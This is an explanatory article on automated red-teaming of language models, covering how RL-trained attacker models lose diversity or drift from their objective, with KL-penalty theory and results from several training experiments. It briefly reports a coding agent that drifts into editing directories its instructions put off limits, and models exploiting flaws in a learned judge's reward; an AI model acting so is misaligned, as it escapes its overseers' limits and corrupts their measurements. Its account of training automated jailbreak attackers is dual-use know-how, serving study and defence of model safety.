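# Objective drift and diversity collapse in long-running language model attackers

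## How an automated attack loop works and the two ways it fails

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The practice began in the 1960s with Cold War simulations that the United States military ran to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). In its *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the practice for AI as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". To red team a language model, a tester writes inputs and checks whether the model does something it should not, such as insulting someone, revealing a private phone number, or following instructions in a stranger's email.

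At first people did most of this work by hand. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks, but the number of possible inputs to a language model is practically unlimited. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, cite the chatbot Tay as a warning. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. Perez and colleagues proposed that a second language model should write the tests, and theirs wrote half a million questions, about thirteen times the size of the handwritten collection.

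Developers now rely on automated attackers. Google DeepMind (2025) automated its attacks on its Gemini models because finding vulnerabilities by hand was slow and the models kept changing. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that succeeded in 84% of a set of test scenarios where human red teamers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI also used the attacker's output to train a later model, GPT-5.6, to resist such attacks. An attacker's faults therefore affect both the test results and the training data. Over a long run, an attacker tends to fail by repeating itself (diversity collapse) or by no longer pursuing the objective it was given (objective drift).

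### One turn of the loop

An adversarial loop starts from an objective, usually a behaviour that the target, the model under test, should refuse or avoid. The attacker, a language model, writes an attempt to elicit that behaviour. The target responds, and a judge scores the response. The score then goes back in some form to shape the attacker's next attempt.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a complete loop of this kind. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours. A smaller model, the target, answers all 1,536, and a classifier marks each answer 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The attacker is then updated. After two such passes, the target is also trained, on examples that favour a short refusal over the harmful answer, which makes it a defender. This completes one round, and twelve rounds produced 36,864 attacks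 per run.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop in which the judge can be a classifier, another language model or a fixed rule. In each case, the judge's score is the attacker's only evidence of success, and judges can have unexpected biases. Perez and colleagues used a classifier that labelled the attacker's questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. A human adversary had opened every conversation in its training data, so the classifier was too likely to rate opening lines as offensive. Putting the word "Hello" in front of each question cut the number labelled offensive by the same factor.

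### Where the loop keeps what it has learned

Feedback helps only if the attack loop keeps it for the next attempt. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out that red-teaming methods differ in what they retain for reuse, and most of them store it in the attacker's weights, an outside archive, or the attacker's context.

Weights are the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, that determine which text it produces. Reinforcement learning changes these weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the model generates many outputs, each output receives a reward (a single number for how good it was), and training shifts the weights to make well-rewarded text more likely. In Tava's version, an attack's influence depends on how it did against the other 15 attacks on the same behaviour. Its influence is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the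 group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success counts for about 1.7 and each failure for about −0.6, whether or not the four successes are alike. If all succeed or all fail, every value is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

Training of this sort can move a model far from where it began, sometimes until it produces nonsense that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute their probabilities over the next piece of text. The KL penalty penalizes the model during training for diverging from a frozen copy of its starting version. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the purpose as keeping the outputs from straying too far from those of the initial model. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty.

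Search methods can work without changing the model's weights. They store earlier attempts in an archive outside the model and use them to generate new ones. Quality-diversity search, for example, keeps the best attempt in each of many categories.

The third store is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes an attacker that uses this store. After a failed attempt, the target's own session generates a criticism of the attack. The attacker then writes a new attempt using that criticism, the last attempt and the history of earlier ones. The episode ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out, and the lessons are lost unless someone saves the text. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) attributes the weaker performance of search-based attackers, compared with those trained by reinforcement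 learning, to their typically starting from scratch on every new task. It introduces a system that carries knowledge over from one task to the next.

Where a bad habit is stored determines how long it lasts and how it can be removed. A habit in the weights outlasts the run and takes more training to remove. A person can at least inspect and prune a lopsided archive. A habit that exists only in the context window disappears when the operator clears the window, but until then every new attempt may add to it.

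### Diversity collapse and objective drift

Diversity collapse occurs when an attacker's attempts become more alike over a run even though different attempts would also succeed. If the target has only one weakness, repeatedly exploiting it is not diversity collapse, because the attacker has no other weakness to find. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes the typical case, in which an attacker has a high success rate but keeps producing near-duplicates for the same harmful intent.

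Objective drift means that an agent's actions stop serving its assigned objective, which can happen without any single step looking like a change of goal. Research on agents in general calls this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define it as a tendency to deviate from the original objective over time. Their example is a coding agent that at first edits only the files it has permission to change, but later begins to edit directories that its instructions put off limits.

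A run can have either fault without the other. Suppose a public library has a chatbot, and a tester model has the objective of finding questions to which the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. In one run, early questions about public holidays get wrong answers. The tester then generates questions about Easter Monday, Christmas Eve, Easter Monday at another branch and other holidays for a thousand rounds, and misses that the chatbot also gets the summer timetable wrong. Every question serves the objective, so the run has collapsed without drifting. In another run, the questions stay as varied as they were at the start, but they are now about parking, overdue fines and who wrote *Middlemarch*, so the run has drifted without collapsing. The chatbot gets plenty of those wrong too, so a judge that checks only whether an answer is false would give both runs an excellent score. A measure of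 variety would flag only the first run, while a person who compared each question with the objective would flag only the second.

### How researchers measure sameness

Entropy measures how spread out a source's choices are. A coin that always lands heads has zero entropy, a fair coin has more, and a fair die has more still. Researchers compute entropy for a model's choice of the next word, or for the phrases in a finished batch of text. In a batch, it falls as the same few phrases take over. An attacker can still vary its words while repeating the same kind of attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), whose attacker collapsed onto a narrow set of framings, found that existing remedies for falling entropy acted mainly on word choice and did not make the attacks more diverse.

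Self-BLEU, introduced in *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), measures how much wording the texts in a collection share. It is based on BLEU, an older score for how closely a text matches a set of reference texts, which looks at the short word sequences they have in common. Self-BLEU scores each text against all the others and takes the average, so a high value means that the texts are alike. A larger collection offers more chances of a match, so researchers compare samples of equal size, as *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work that found Self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse, the machine-learning term for a generator producing only one output or a small family of very similar ones.

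Text embeddings are meant to capture similarity in meaning even when two texts share hardly any words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as a vector, the cosine distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Tava averages this distance over all pairs of attacks on the same behaviour and divides by the untrained attacker's average to get attack diversity retention. This ended near 0.62 in three recent runs, which means that more than a third of the original diversity was lost.

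Comparing only attacks that target the same behaviour avoids one source of error. *CoFiBreak* shows that embedding distance mixes up an attack's method with its intent, so two attacks that use the same trick can look far apart because they ask for different things. But according to *PIPETTE* (2026), attackers with a training term for diversity can satisfy it by rewording a few strategies. High similarity on any of these measures is therefore fairly good evidence of collapse, while low similarity is weaker evidence of real variety.

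### The first clear case

The 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues shows collapse very clearly, though its models are long obsolete. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters (weights). The attacker was also Gopher. A much smaller version of the same model judged each reply by estimating the probability that it was offensive.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, the researchers first prompted an attacker with no special training to write questions to ask someone. Of its half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They then trained attackers in two stages. The attacker first learned to imitate the questions that had worked. Reinforcement learning then gave it a higher reward the higher the judge's estimated probability that the reply was offensive, and penalized it for any output without a question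 mark. To stop the attacker from "collapsing to a single, high-reward generation", the researchers added a KL penalty and tried three weights for it. The paper's appendix reports the results on several measures, alongside those for questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

| Source of the questions | KL weight | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences | Entropy |
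|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | none | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 9.20 |
| Trained attacker | 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 |
| Trained attacker | 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 |
| Trained attacker | 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 |
| Paid human adversaries | none | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 |

At the highest penalty weight, 0.40, the attacker did slightly better than the human adversaries, and its questions were nearly as varied. Lowering the weight to 0.35 doubled its success rate and cut the share of unique word sequences almost in half. At 0.30, more than 40% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had found that such questions worked. All the measures of variety fall together, so the known faults of Self-BLEU do not explain the result. Three settings on one chatbot are too few to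 show how much variety attackers generally lose as their success rate rises.

The untrained attacker caused 18,444 chatbot failures, which Perez and colleagues sorted into clusters of similar questions. They found several distinct kinds. In some, the chatbot went along with an objectionable premise, and in others it turned vulgar when the conversation became personal. Because the chatbot had these other weaknesses to find, the trained attacker's focus on invisibility was diversity collapse. It was not objective drift, since questions about invisibility served the attacker's objective of drawing offensive replies very well.

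The attack success rate counts attempts, so it can be high even if every successful attack exploits the same weakness. A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know how many different weaknesses it has, because an outsider needs only one attack that the developer missed. When attacks also serve as training data, the defender practices only against the kinds it meets; *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests this as a possible reason why its defender struggled with unfamiliar attacks. Variety is useful only if the attacks work, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) observed that automated attackers often either repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that failed. Developers therefore want coverage, the share of the full range of successful attacks that the search has found. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that coverage has since become an explicit objective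 in the red teaming of agents. The pipeline for Google's Gemini 4, for example, rewards novel techniques, but Google has published no coverage figures for it.

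## Theory: why maximising reward narrows an attacker

In the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, the attacker's questions grew more alike as its success rate rose. One cause is the optimum, the mix of attacks that would score best if training worked perfectly. The other is the training process, which can narrow an attacker even when a varied mix would score just as well.

### The optimum without a penalty

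An attacker can be treated as a probability distribution over all the texts it might write. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning looks for the distribution with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward of all texts, weighted by the probability of writing each one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the result. If one text has a higher reward than all others, the best attacker writes it every time, because any probability given to other texts lowers the average. If several texts tie for the highest reward, the best attacker divides all its probability among them, in any proportions.

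If one attack succeeds in 90% of attempts and a completely different one in 89%, an attacker that maximises expected reward never uses the second. This is true even when the judge gives only a pass or a fail, because the target's replies vary between attempts, so an attack's expected reward is its success rate.

Korbak and colleagues stress that more exploration would not prevent the narrowing, since the optimum is the same even for an attacker that has tried every possible text. A perfect reward would not prevent it either, because the optimum would still be to produce only the single best attack.

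### The optimum with a KL penalty

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the starting model writes text x, p(x) the trained model's probability, r(x) the reward and β (beta) the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p₀(x)].

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence. To find the best p, define a new distribution

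p\*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log [p\*(x) / p₀(x)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(x) in the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

β log Z − β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p\*(x)].

The first term does not depend on p. The second is β times the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when p equals p\*.

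Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In their view, the penalty is why a trained model can keep the fluency and diversity of the original.

How much diversity it keeps depends on the numbers. Dividing p\* for one attack, a, by p\* for another, b, removes Z:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β).

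*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this ratio. The table gives the ratio for three pairs of attacks.

| β | Equally likely at the start, rewards 1.0 and 0.9 | 9% and 1% at the start, equal rewards | 9% and 1% at the start, rewards 0.9 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 for the better attack | 9 to 1 for the common attack | 3.3 to 1 for the common attack |
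| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 for the better attack | 9 to 1 for the common attack | 1.2 to 1 for the common attack |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 for the better attack | 9 to 1 for the common attack | 2,400 to 1 for the rare attack |
| 0.001 | over 10⁴³ to 1 for the better attack | 9 to 1 for the common attack | over 10⁴² to 1 for the rare attack |

When two attacks are equally likely at the start, a small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in frequency as β falls. For example, if one attack works every time and the other works nine times out of ten, the second almost disappears when β is small.

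When the rewards are equal, the exponential term is 1, so the ratio between the two attacks stays at its starting value for every β. The rare attack can still become more frequent in absolute terms. If the other 90% of the starting attempts all fail, then at a β of 0.1 nearly all of their probability moves to the two successful attacks, which end up near 90% and 10%. The rare attack is still nine times rarer than the common one. An attack that started a million times rarer would stay a million times rarer, even with a weaker penalty.

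When the rare attack is also the better one, β determines which of the two dominates. They are equally frequent only at a β of about 0.046, and for β between about 0.035 and 0.066, neither is more than twice as frequent as the other. Outside that range, adjusting the penalty mostly replaces one dominant attack with the other. With dozens of attacks, each with its own reward and starting probability, generally no single β balances them all.

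### Whether the objective itself specifies collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a collapsed model is often the correct solution to the problem its developers set. They describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that strength a reward gap of 0.1 between attacks leaves effectively only one. A better algorithm or a longer run would not bring back the others, because it would only move the model closer to the same optimum. The 2022 experiment used a graded reward and its attacks became less varied at weaker penalties, which is consistent with this account, though the evidence is limited.

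They also asked a model with three billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either answer equally. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred, but a few apparently settled on the number that had been less likely at the start. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it cannot fully explain these results. Something in the training process must have added to the effect.

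Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), rescales the rewards so that the optimum itself is varied. In each batch, MARA picks as its anchor the successful attempt that the starting model was most likely to write. Every successful attempt then receives the anchor's reward plus a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was than the anchor. With starting probabilities of 9% and 1% and a β of 0.05, the rare attack gets a bonus of about 0.11. The exponential turns this into a factor of nine, which cancels the starting ratio.

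With this change, many runs on the number task gave 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, MARA beat two standard training methods on all but one measure of diversity. In a drug-design task, it found somewhat more distinct high-scoring molecules on average, but broader measures of their chemical variety hardly changed.

MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual successful texts regardless of how similar they are, which is a limitation for red teaming. If one trick has a thousand successful phrasings and another has ten, the rescaled optimum gives the first trick a hundred times as much probability as the second.

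### How training narrows an attacker among equally good attacks

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, a model that always repeats one correct answer and a model that uses all correct answers equally often both reach the maximum score. Which one emerges depends on the course of training.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, study this process in a bandit, a simplified problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of a few options and receives a reward. Several options give a reward of 1, and one gives 0. The learner is trained with one of two standard rules, REINFORCE or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). REINFORCE makes the option just tried more likely, in proportion to the reward. GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its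 group, as Tava's attacker does. According to their theorem, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, either rule ends with all the probability on one of the options that give 1, and chance helps decide which one.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove chance from the picture and still find a feedback loop. In their model, the logarithm of the ratio between attacks a and b grows at the rate

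p(a) × A(a) − p(b) × A(b),

where A, the advantage, is an attack's reward minus the attacker's current average reward. Each attack's frequency multiplies the push it receives. Suppose an attacker uses one successful attack 30% of the time and an equally successful one 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.4, so both attacks have an advantage of 0.6, but the push is 0.18 for the common attack and 0.06 for the rare one. If all failures count as a single option, solving the equation shows the ratio between the two attacks rising from 3 to 1 at the start to 6 to 1 when failures have fallen to 18% of attempts, and to 21 to 1 when they have fallen to about 1%. With a KL penalty and equal rewards, the optimum would have kept it at 3 to 1.

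The push fades as failures disappear, because an attacker that always succeeds has an average reward of 1 and no attack has an advantage. Learning then stops under GRPO, but under simpler rules chance can keep narrowing the model. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to find routes through a network of 100 points. They prove that, without a KL penalty, the model's expected distance from an even spread over the correct next steps never shrinks, even after it has stopped making mistakes. In their experiment, the number of different correct routes kept falling after the model reached 100% training accuracy. The model ended with one route for each pair of points, and its accuracy on new pairs got worse.

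Maximising reward can narrow a model even when it starts out equally likely to produce each correct output. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues, three correct outputs had the same starting probability. GRPO amplified whichever one appeared most often in the early samples, and the model collapsed onto it. These results show the direction of change in simplified models, but training experiments are needed to measure how fast a real attacker narrows.

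### The case that regularization preserves variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) studies a game that resembles an attack loop, in which a generator plants errors in mathematical solutions and a detector learns to catch them. Both have a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for spreading probability widely. With these terms, the optimum gives every possible output some probability, which the paper presents as protection against mode collapse. The formula for p\* supports the mathematical claim, because an exponential is never zero and so every text the starting model might write keeps some probability.

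But giving every attack some probability produces useful variety only if the attacks turn up within the number of attempts someone will actually make. An attacker that prefers one attack to another by 22,000 to 1 would use the weaker one once or twice in a run of 36,864 attacks, the size of Tava's. At 10⁴³ to 1 it would never use it. Even the attacker that fixed on invisibility in the 2022 experiment could in principle have written any question.

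The same applies during training. Lochab and colleagues show that an option rarely appears in a group if its probability is far below one divided by the group size. For example, an attack with a probability of 0.1% appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16. When it is absent, it gets no reinforcement, and reinforcing the successful attacks that do appear lowers its probability.

A more substantial objection is that a KL penalty can preserve variety among successful outputs, which is the variety that matters. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good options keep their initial relative shares. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves diversity when the starting model is reasonably capable, but lowers accuracy somewhat. In their experiments, runs with the penalty kept many different routes, and a stronger penalty kept more. Sinha and colleagues,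 who call collapse unavoidable when training maximizes expected reward alone, also accept that a carefully tuned KL penalty counteracts it.

When rewards are equal, these results match the calculation by GX-Chen and colleagues that the starting ratio survives. The papers disagree about whether that is good, which depends on the starting model. A penalty that preserves the ratio suits a red team if the untrained attacker already uses ten kinds of successful attack in fair proportions, but if 99% of its successes come from one kind, the penalty preserves that imbalance. When some attacks succeed more often than others, a weak penalty will not preserve even a good starting mix.

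An entropy bonus can do more for rare attacks. By GX-Chen and colleagues' calculation, a bonus as strong as the KL penalty reduces a starting ratio of 9 to 1 to its square root, 3 to 1. But it also raises the probability of attempts that fail. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), Gai, Zeng and colleagues found that an entropy bonus improved results on a number puzzle with many valid solutions but worsened them on a mathematics test with few. A red team does not know in advance how many different attacks will work, so it cannot easily tell whether the bonus will help. Gai and colleagues suggest rewarding rarity only among correct answers, which improved both accuracy and diversity in their experiments. An entropy bonus also may not be enough to preserve diversity. When Sinha and colleagues used GRPO with an entropy bonus to train a model on a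 grid with four equally rewarding regions, the model still put most of its probability on one region.

Researchers also disagree about whether the form of the KL divergence causes collapse. The usual "reverse" form averages over texts that the trained model writes, so a good text that the model never writes adds little to the penalty. The "forward" form averages over texts from the distribution that the model should match, so a missing text adds a lot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute collapse to the reverse form. They added a training term that approximates the forward one, and a score for solution quality on hard optimization puzzles rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the distinction matters mainly for models too simple to fit several peaks at once, and in their number task training collapsed with either form of penalty. The improvement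 that Li and colleagues report does not settle the question, because their new term also changes the optimum by pulling the model towards probabilities that depend on reward alone and away from the starting model's preferences.

### Where a real attack loop departs from the theory

Most of these results assume that each attack has a fixed reward. In a loop that also trains the defender, the reward for a favourite attack falls as the defender learns to refuse it, and a different attack becomes optimal. An attacker could therefore repeat itself within each round and still vary its attacks somewhat over the whole run, but it can switch only if it still samples the alternatives. Lochab and colleagues prove that spreading attempts evenly over working solutions is the safest strategy when any fixed number of them could stop working. If ten attacks work and the defender learns to stop three, an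 evenly spread attacker keeps 70% of its successes, while one that relies on a single attack may keep none.

The defender's learning can also prevent the process from settling. Juneja and colleagues note that without regularization, two models that train against each other can cycle or diverge. They prove that with regularization, an idealized version of the game converges to an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. They do not claim that training a real network finds that equilibrium.

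A faulty judge causes a different problem. The theory applies to the reward the judge gives, so p\* magnifies the judge's errors along with everything else. If the judge overrates one kind of attempt by 0.1, then at a β of 0.01 the optimum favours that kind by an extra factor of about 22,000. Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a consistent bias does not. Korbak and colleagues point out that a learned reward is always a stand-in for what people want and that language models can exploit its mistakes. A weaker penalty makes this exploitation worse. *SAGE*, a method that adjusts the starting model's role in the KL penalty, keeps the penalty partly because removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward.

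Maximising reward causes objective drift when the attempts that the judge overrates do not serve the assigned objective. Suppose the judge accepts any false answer, and the library chatbot gets literary questions wrong slightly more often than questions about opening hours. At a low β, the optimal attacker then asks almost entirely about books, so it has both drifted and collapsed. Remedies that favour rare successes do not correct this, because they also favour rare attempts that the judge has wrongly passed.

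Finally, p\* is calculated from the reward of every possible attack, whereas a real training loop gets rewards only for the attacks it samples. Gai and colleagues prove that, even with a KL penalty, a correct answer that was more likely at the start is also more likely to gain probability. In a group of 16 attempts, an attack with a probability of 9% has a 78% chance of appearing, and one with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance. Their theoretical model gives a reward of zero to any attack that training has not sampled. If only the first attack appears, the optimal ratio of the first to the second at a β of 0.05 rises from 9 to 1 to more than four billion to 1, although both work equally well. A long run gives the rare attack more chances to appear, but each time the common attack succeeds without it, the rare attack tends to become less likely to appear in the next group.

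## Training experiments that measure the narrowing

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a paper from June 2026, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft used GRPO to train an attacker and a defender in turn, ten steps each. Before training, the attacker, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded on 23% of a held-out set of harmful requests against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with one message per attempt. After training, it succeeded on 79%. But it also came to present almost every request in one of a few framings, which the researchers list as a limitation of their method.

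### Two remedies that act on word choice

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to restore variety by controlling the entropy of the attacker's next-token choices (a token is a word or piece of a word). They trained three copies of the attacker for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1, and each copy then wrote eight attacks for every test request. Self-BLEU here runs from 0 to 1.

| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | Entropy-flow balancing |
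|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The adaptive entropy bonus switched on when the attacker's average entropy fell below a set level, grew when attacks were failing, and applied only to the first five tokens, where the attacker chooses its approach. It raised both measures of variety a little but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. It was also hard to tune. When the researchers raised its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15, the bonus overwhelmed the rest of the training signal and the attacker wrote incoherent text. Even at the workable setting, reading the attacks showed that their surface details varied more but their approach stayed much the same.

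Entropy-flow balancing (on-policy entropy-flow optimization, or OPEFO) rescales the training signal so that tokens that raise entropy offset tokens that lower it. It kept entropy stable but left the dominant strategy unchanged. This was a mild test, because the two kinds of token were already close to balance. Still, the result shows that an attacker can settle on one strategy while its token entropy holds steady. The comparison did not include an untrained attacker, so it can rank the remedies but not measure how much variety training had removed.

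Token-level remedies probably fail because a strategy is a series of choices that fit together. Extra randomness at each token mostly rewords the same plan. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) makes a similar argument outside red teaming. In its experiments, more randomness per token brought limited gains. Perturbing the whole model, so that an attempt follows one alternative plan throughout, worked significantly better.

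Other work outside red teaming finds the same gap between token entropy and real variety. *DyJR* (2026) describes a controlled test in which a model turns questions into database queries. Before reinforcement learning, the model used at least five distinct solution procedures on about 80% of questions, given 32 attempts at each. After GRPO, it used only one on 95% of questions. In a separate comparison, adding a standard entropy bonus to GRPO barely changed average accuracy (29.7 against 29.8), though the comparison covered only one setting of the bonus. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports that, on a question-answering task, the model with the lowest token entropy had the highest functional diversity.

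### What GRPO pays for a success

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward, which reinforces whatever framing works reliably and gives the attacker no incentive to try alternatives. GRPO calculates an attack's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attack's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if one attack succeeds in a group of 16 on the same behaviour, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The successful attack therefore gets an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242, or about 3.9.

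| Successes among 16 attacks | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.9 |

Early in a run, when most attacks fail, a lone success is reinforced very strongly, so the first approach to work on a behaviour gains a head start. Late in a run, when most attacks succeed, the training signal comes mainly from failures. An unusual attack that fails alongside 15 successes gets −3.9, and an approach that works slightly less often than the usual one receives that penalty more often.

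The calculation doesn't compare attacks with one another, so if three of four successes share an approach, that approach receives 5.2 in total and the other receives 1.7. The Microsoft attacker's training was more elaborate, with groups of eight, graded scores and a separate reward for staying on the objective, but none of its rewards depended on how an attack differed from the others.

### A reproduction in three runs

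In November 2026 Tava, also at Microsoft, tested whether the loss of variety would recur when the attacker was rewarded only for success. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Tava added safeguards against known faults of GRPO training, including its bias towards long outputs and its tendency to update on very few useful examples, so that an unstable optimizer alone could not explain any narrowing.

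After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 behaviours that it never trained on. From these Tava computed attack diversity retention:

ADR(u) = Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0).

Here d(b, u) is the mean cosine distance between valid attacks on behaviour b after update u, with u = 0 for the untrained attacker. Both sums include only behaviours with at least two valid attacks at both points. In the second run, for example, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 over 24 updates, giving an ADR of 0.60.

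Tava specified in advance that a run counted as narrowed if its ADR and the whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective. The table shows the ADR at each planned check and the share of behaviours on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1, 4% | 1, 0% | 1, 0% |
| After 8 updates | 1.08, 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
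| After 16 updates | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
| After 24 updates | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

All three runs met the criterion at the last check, and none met it earlier. Success rose as the attacks narrowed, apart from a drop of two behaviours at the end of the first run. By the last check, at least one of eight attempts succeeded for every behaviour in every run. An attacker that had broken down would also write similar texts, but it would not keep succeeding more often.

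Two of the runs became more varied before they narrowed. ADR reached 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two updates in the second. A team that stopped at either point would have concluded that reinforcement learning makes attacks more diverse. ADR in the first run stayed above its starting level for eight updates, so the result can depend on how long the experiment runs.

ADR and first-attempt success moved in opposite directions, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. These correlations do not show that success causes narrowing, because ADR followed the number of updates just as closely, and any two quantities that trend over a run will correlate. Tava stopped after 24 updates partly for budget reasons, having already seen all three confidence intervals below 0.75 at update 22. Stopping then makes the final intervals look somewhat firmer than they are.

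### Where in the loop the narrowing starts

The reproduction had only one training condition, so it could not separate causes. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, went on to compare six candidates:

- The defender adapts, and leaves fewer kinds of attack that still work.
- Some attacks succeed more often than others for reasons unrelated to training.
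- The reward makes successful attacks more likely, so the next batch contains more of them.
- Each update uses at most 512 attacks, and the draw might favour some kinds.
- A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner.
- The measure falls for some other reason, such as longer attacks, while the strategies stay varied.

Tava ran the loop three more times from the same random seed. One run trained both models as before, one froze the defender, and one trained both but halved the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

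| | Both trained | Defender frozen | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner with a frozen defender than with a trained one, which suggests that the defender's adaptation did not cause the narrowing. ADR first fell below 0.75 at update 10 with the frozen defender and at update 16 with the trained one, and by update 24 it was almost the same in both runs. Tava concludes that defender updates delay the narrowing by about six attacker updates but do not prevent it.

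The size of that delay is doubtful. The three earlier runs also trained their defenders, and they crossed the same line at updates 12, 10 and 11. At update 12 their ADR was between 0.70 and 0.76, well above the frozen run but well below the 0.891 of the new co-trained run. Chance has a large effect early in training. The frozen and co-trained runs had identical settings for their first two updates and already differed by 0.16. The evidence that an attacker narrows when its defender is frozen is much stronger than the evidence for how long training the defender delays the narrowing.

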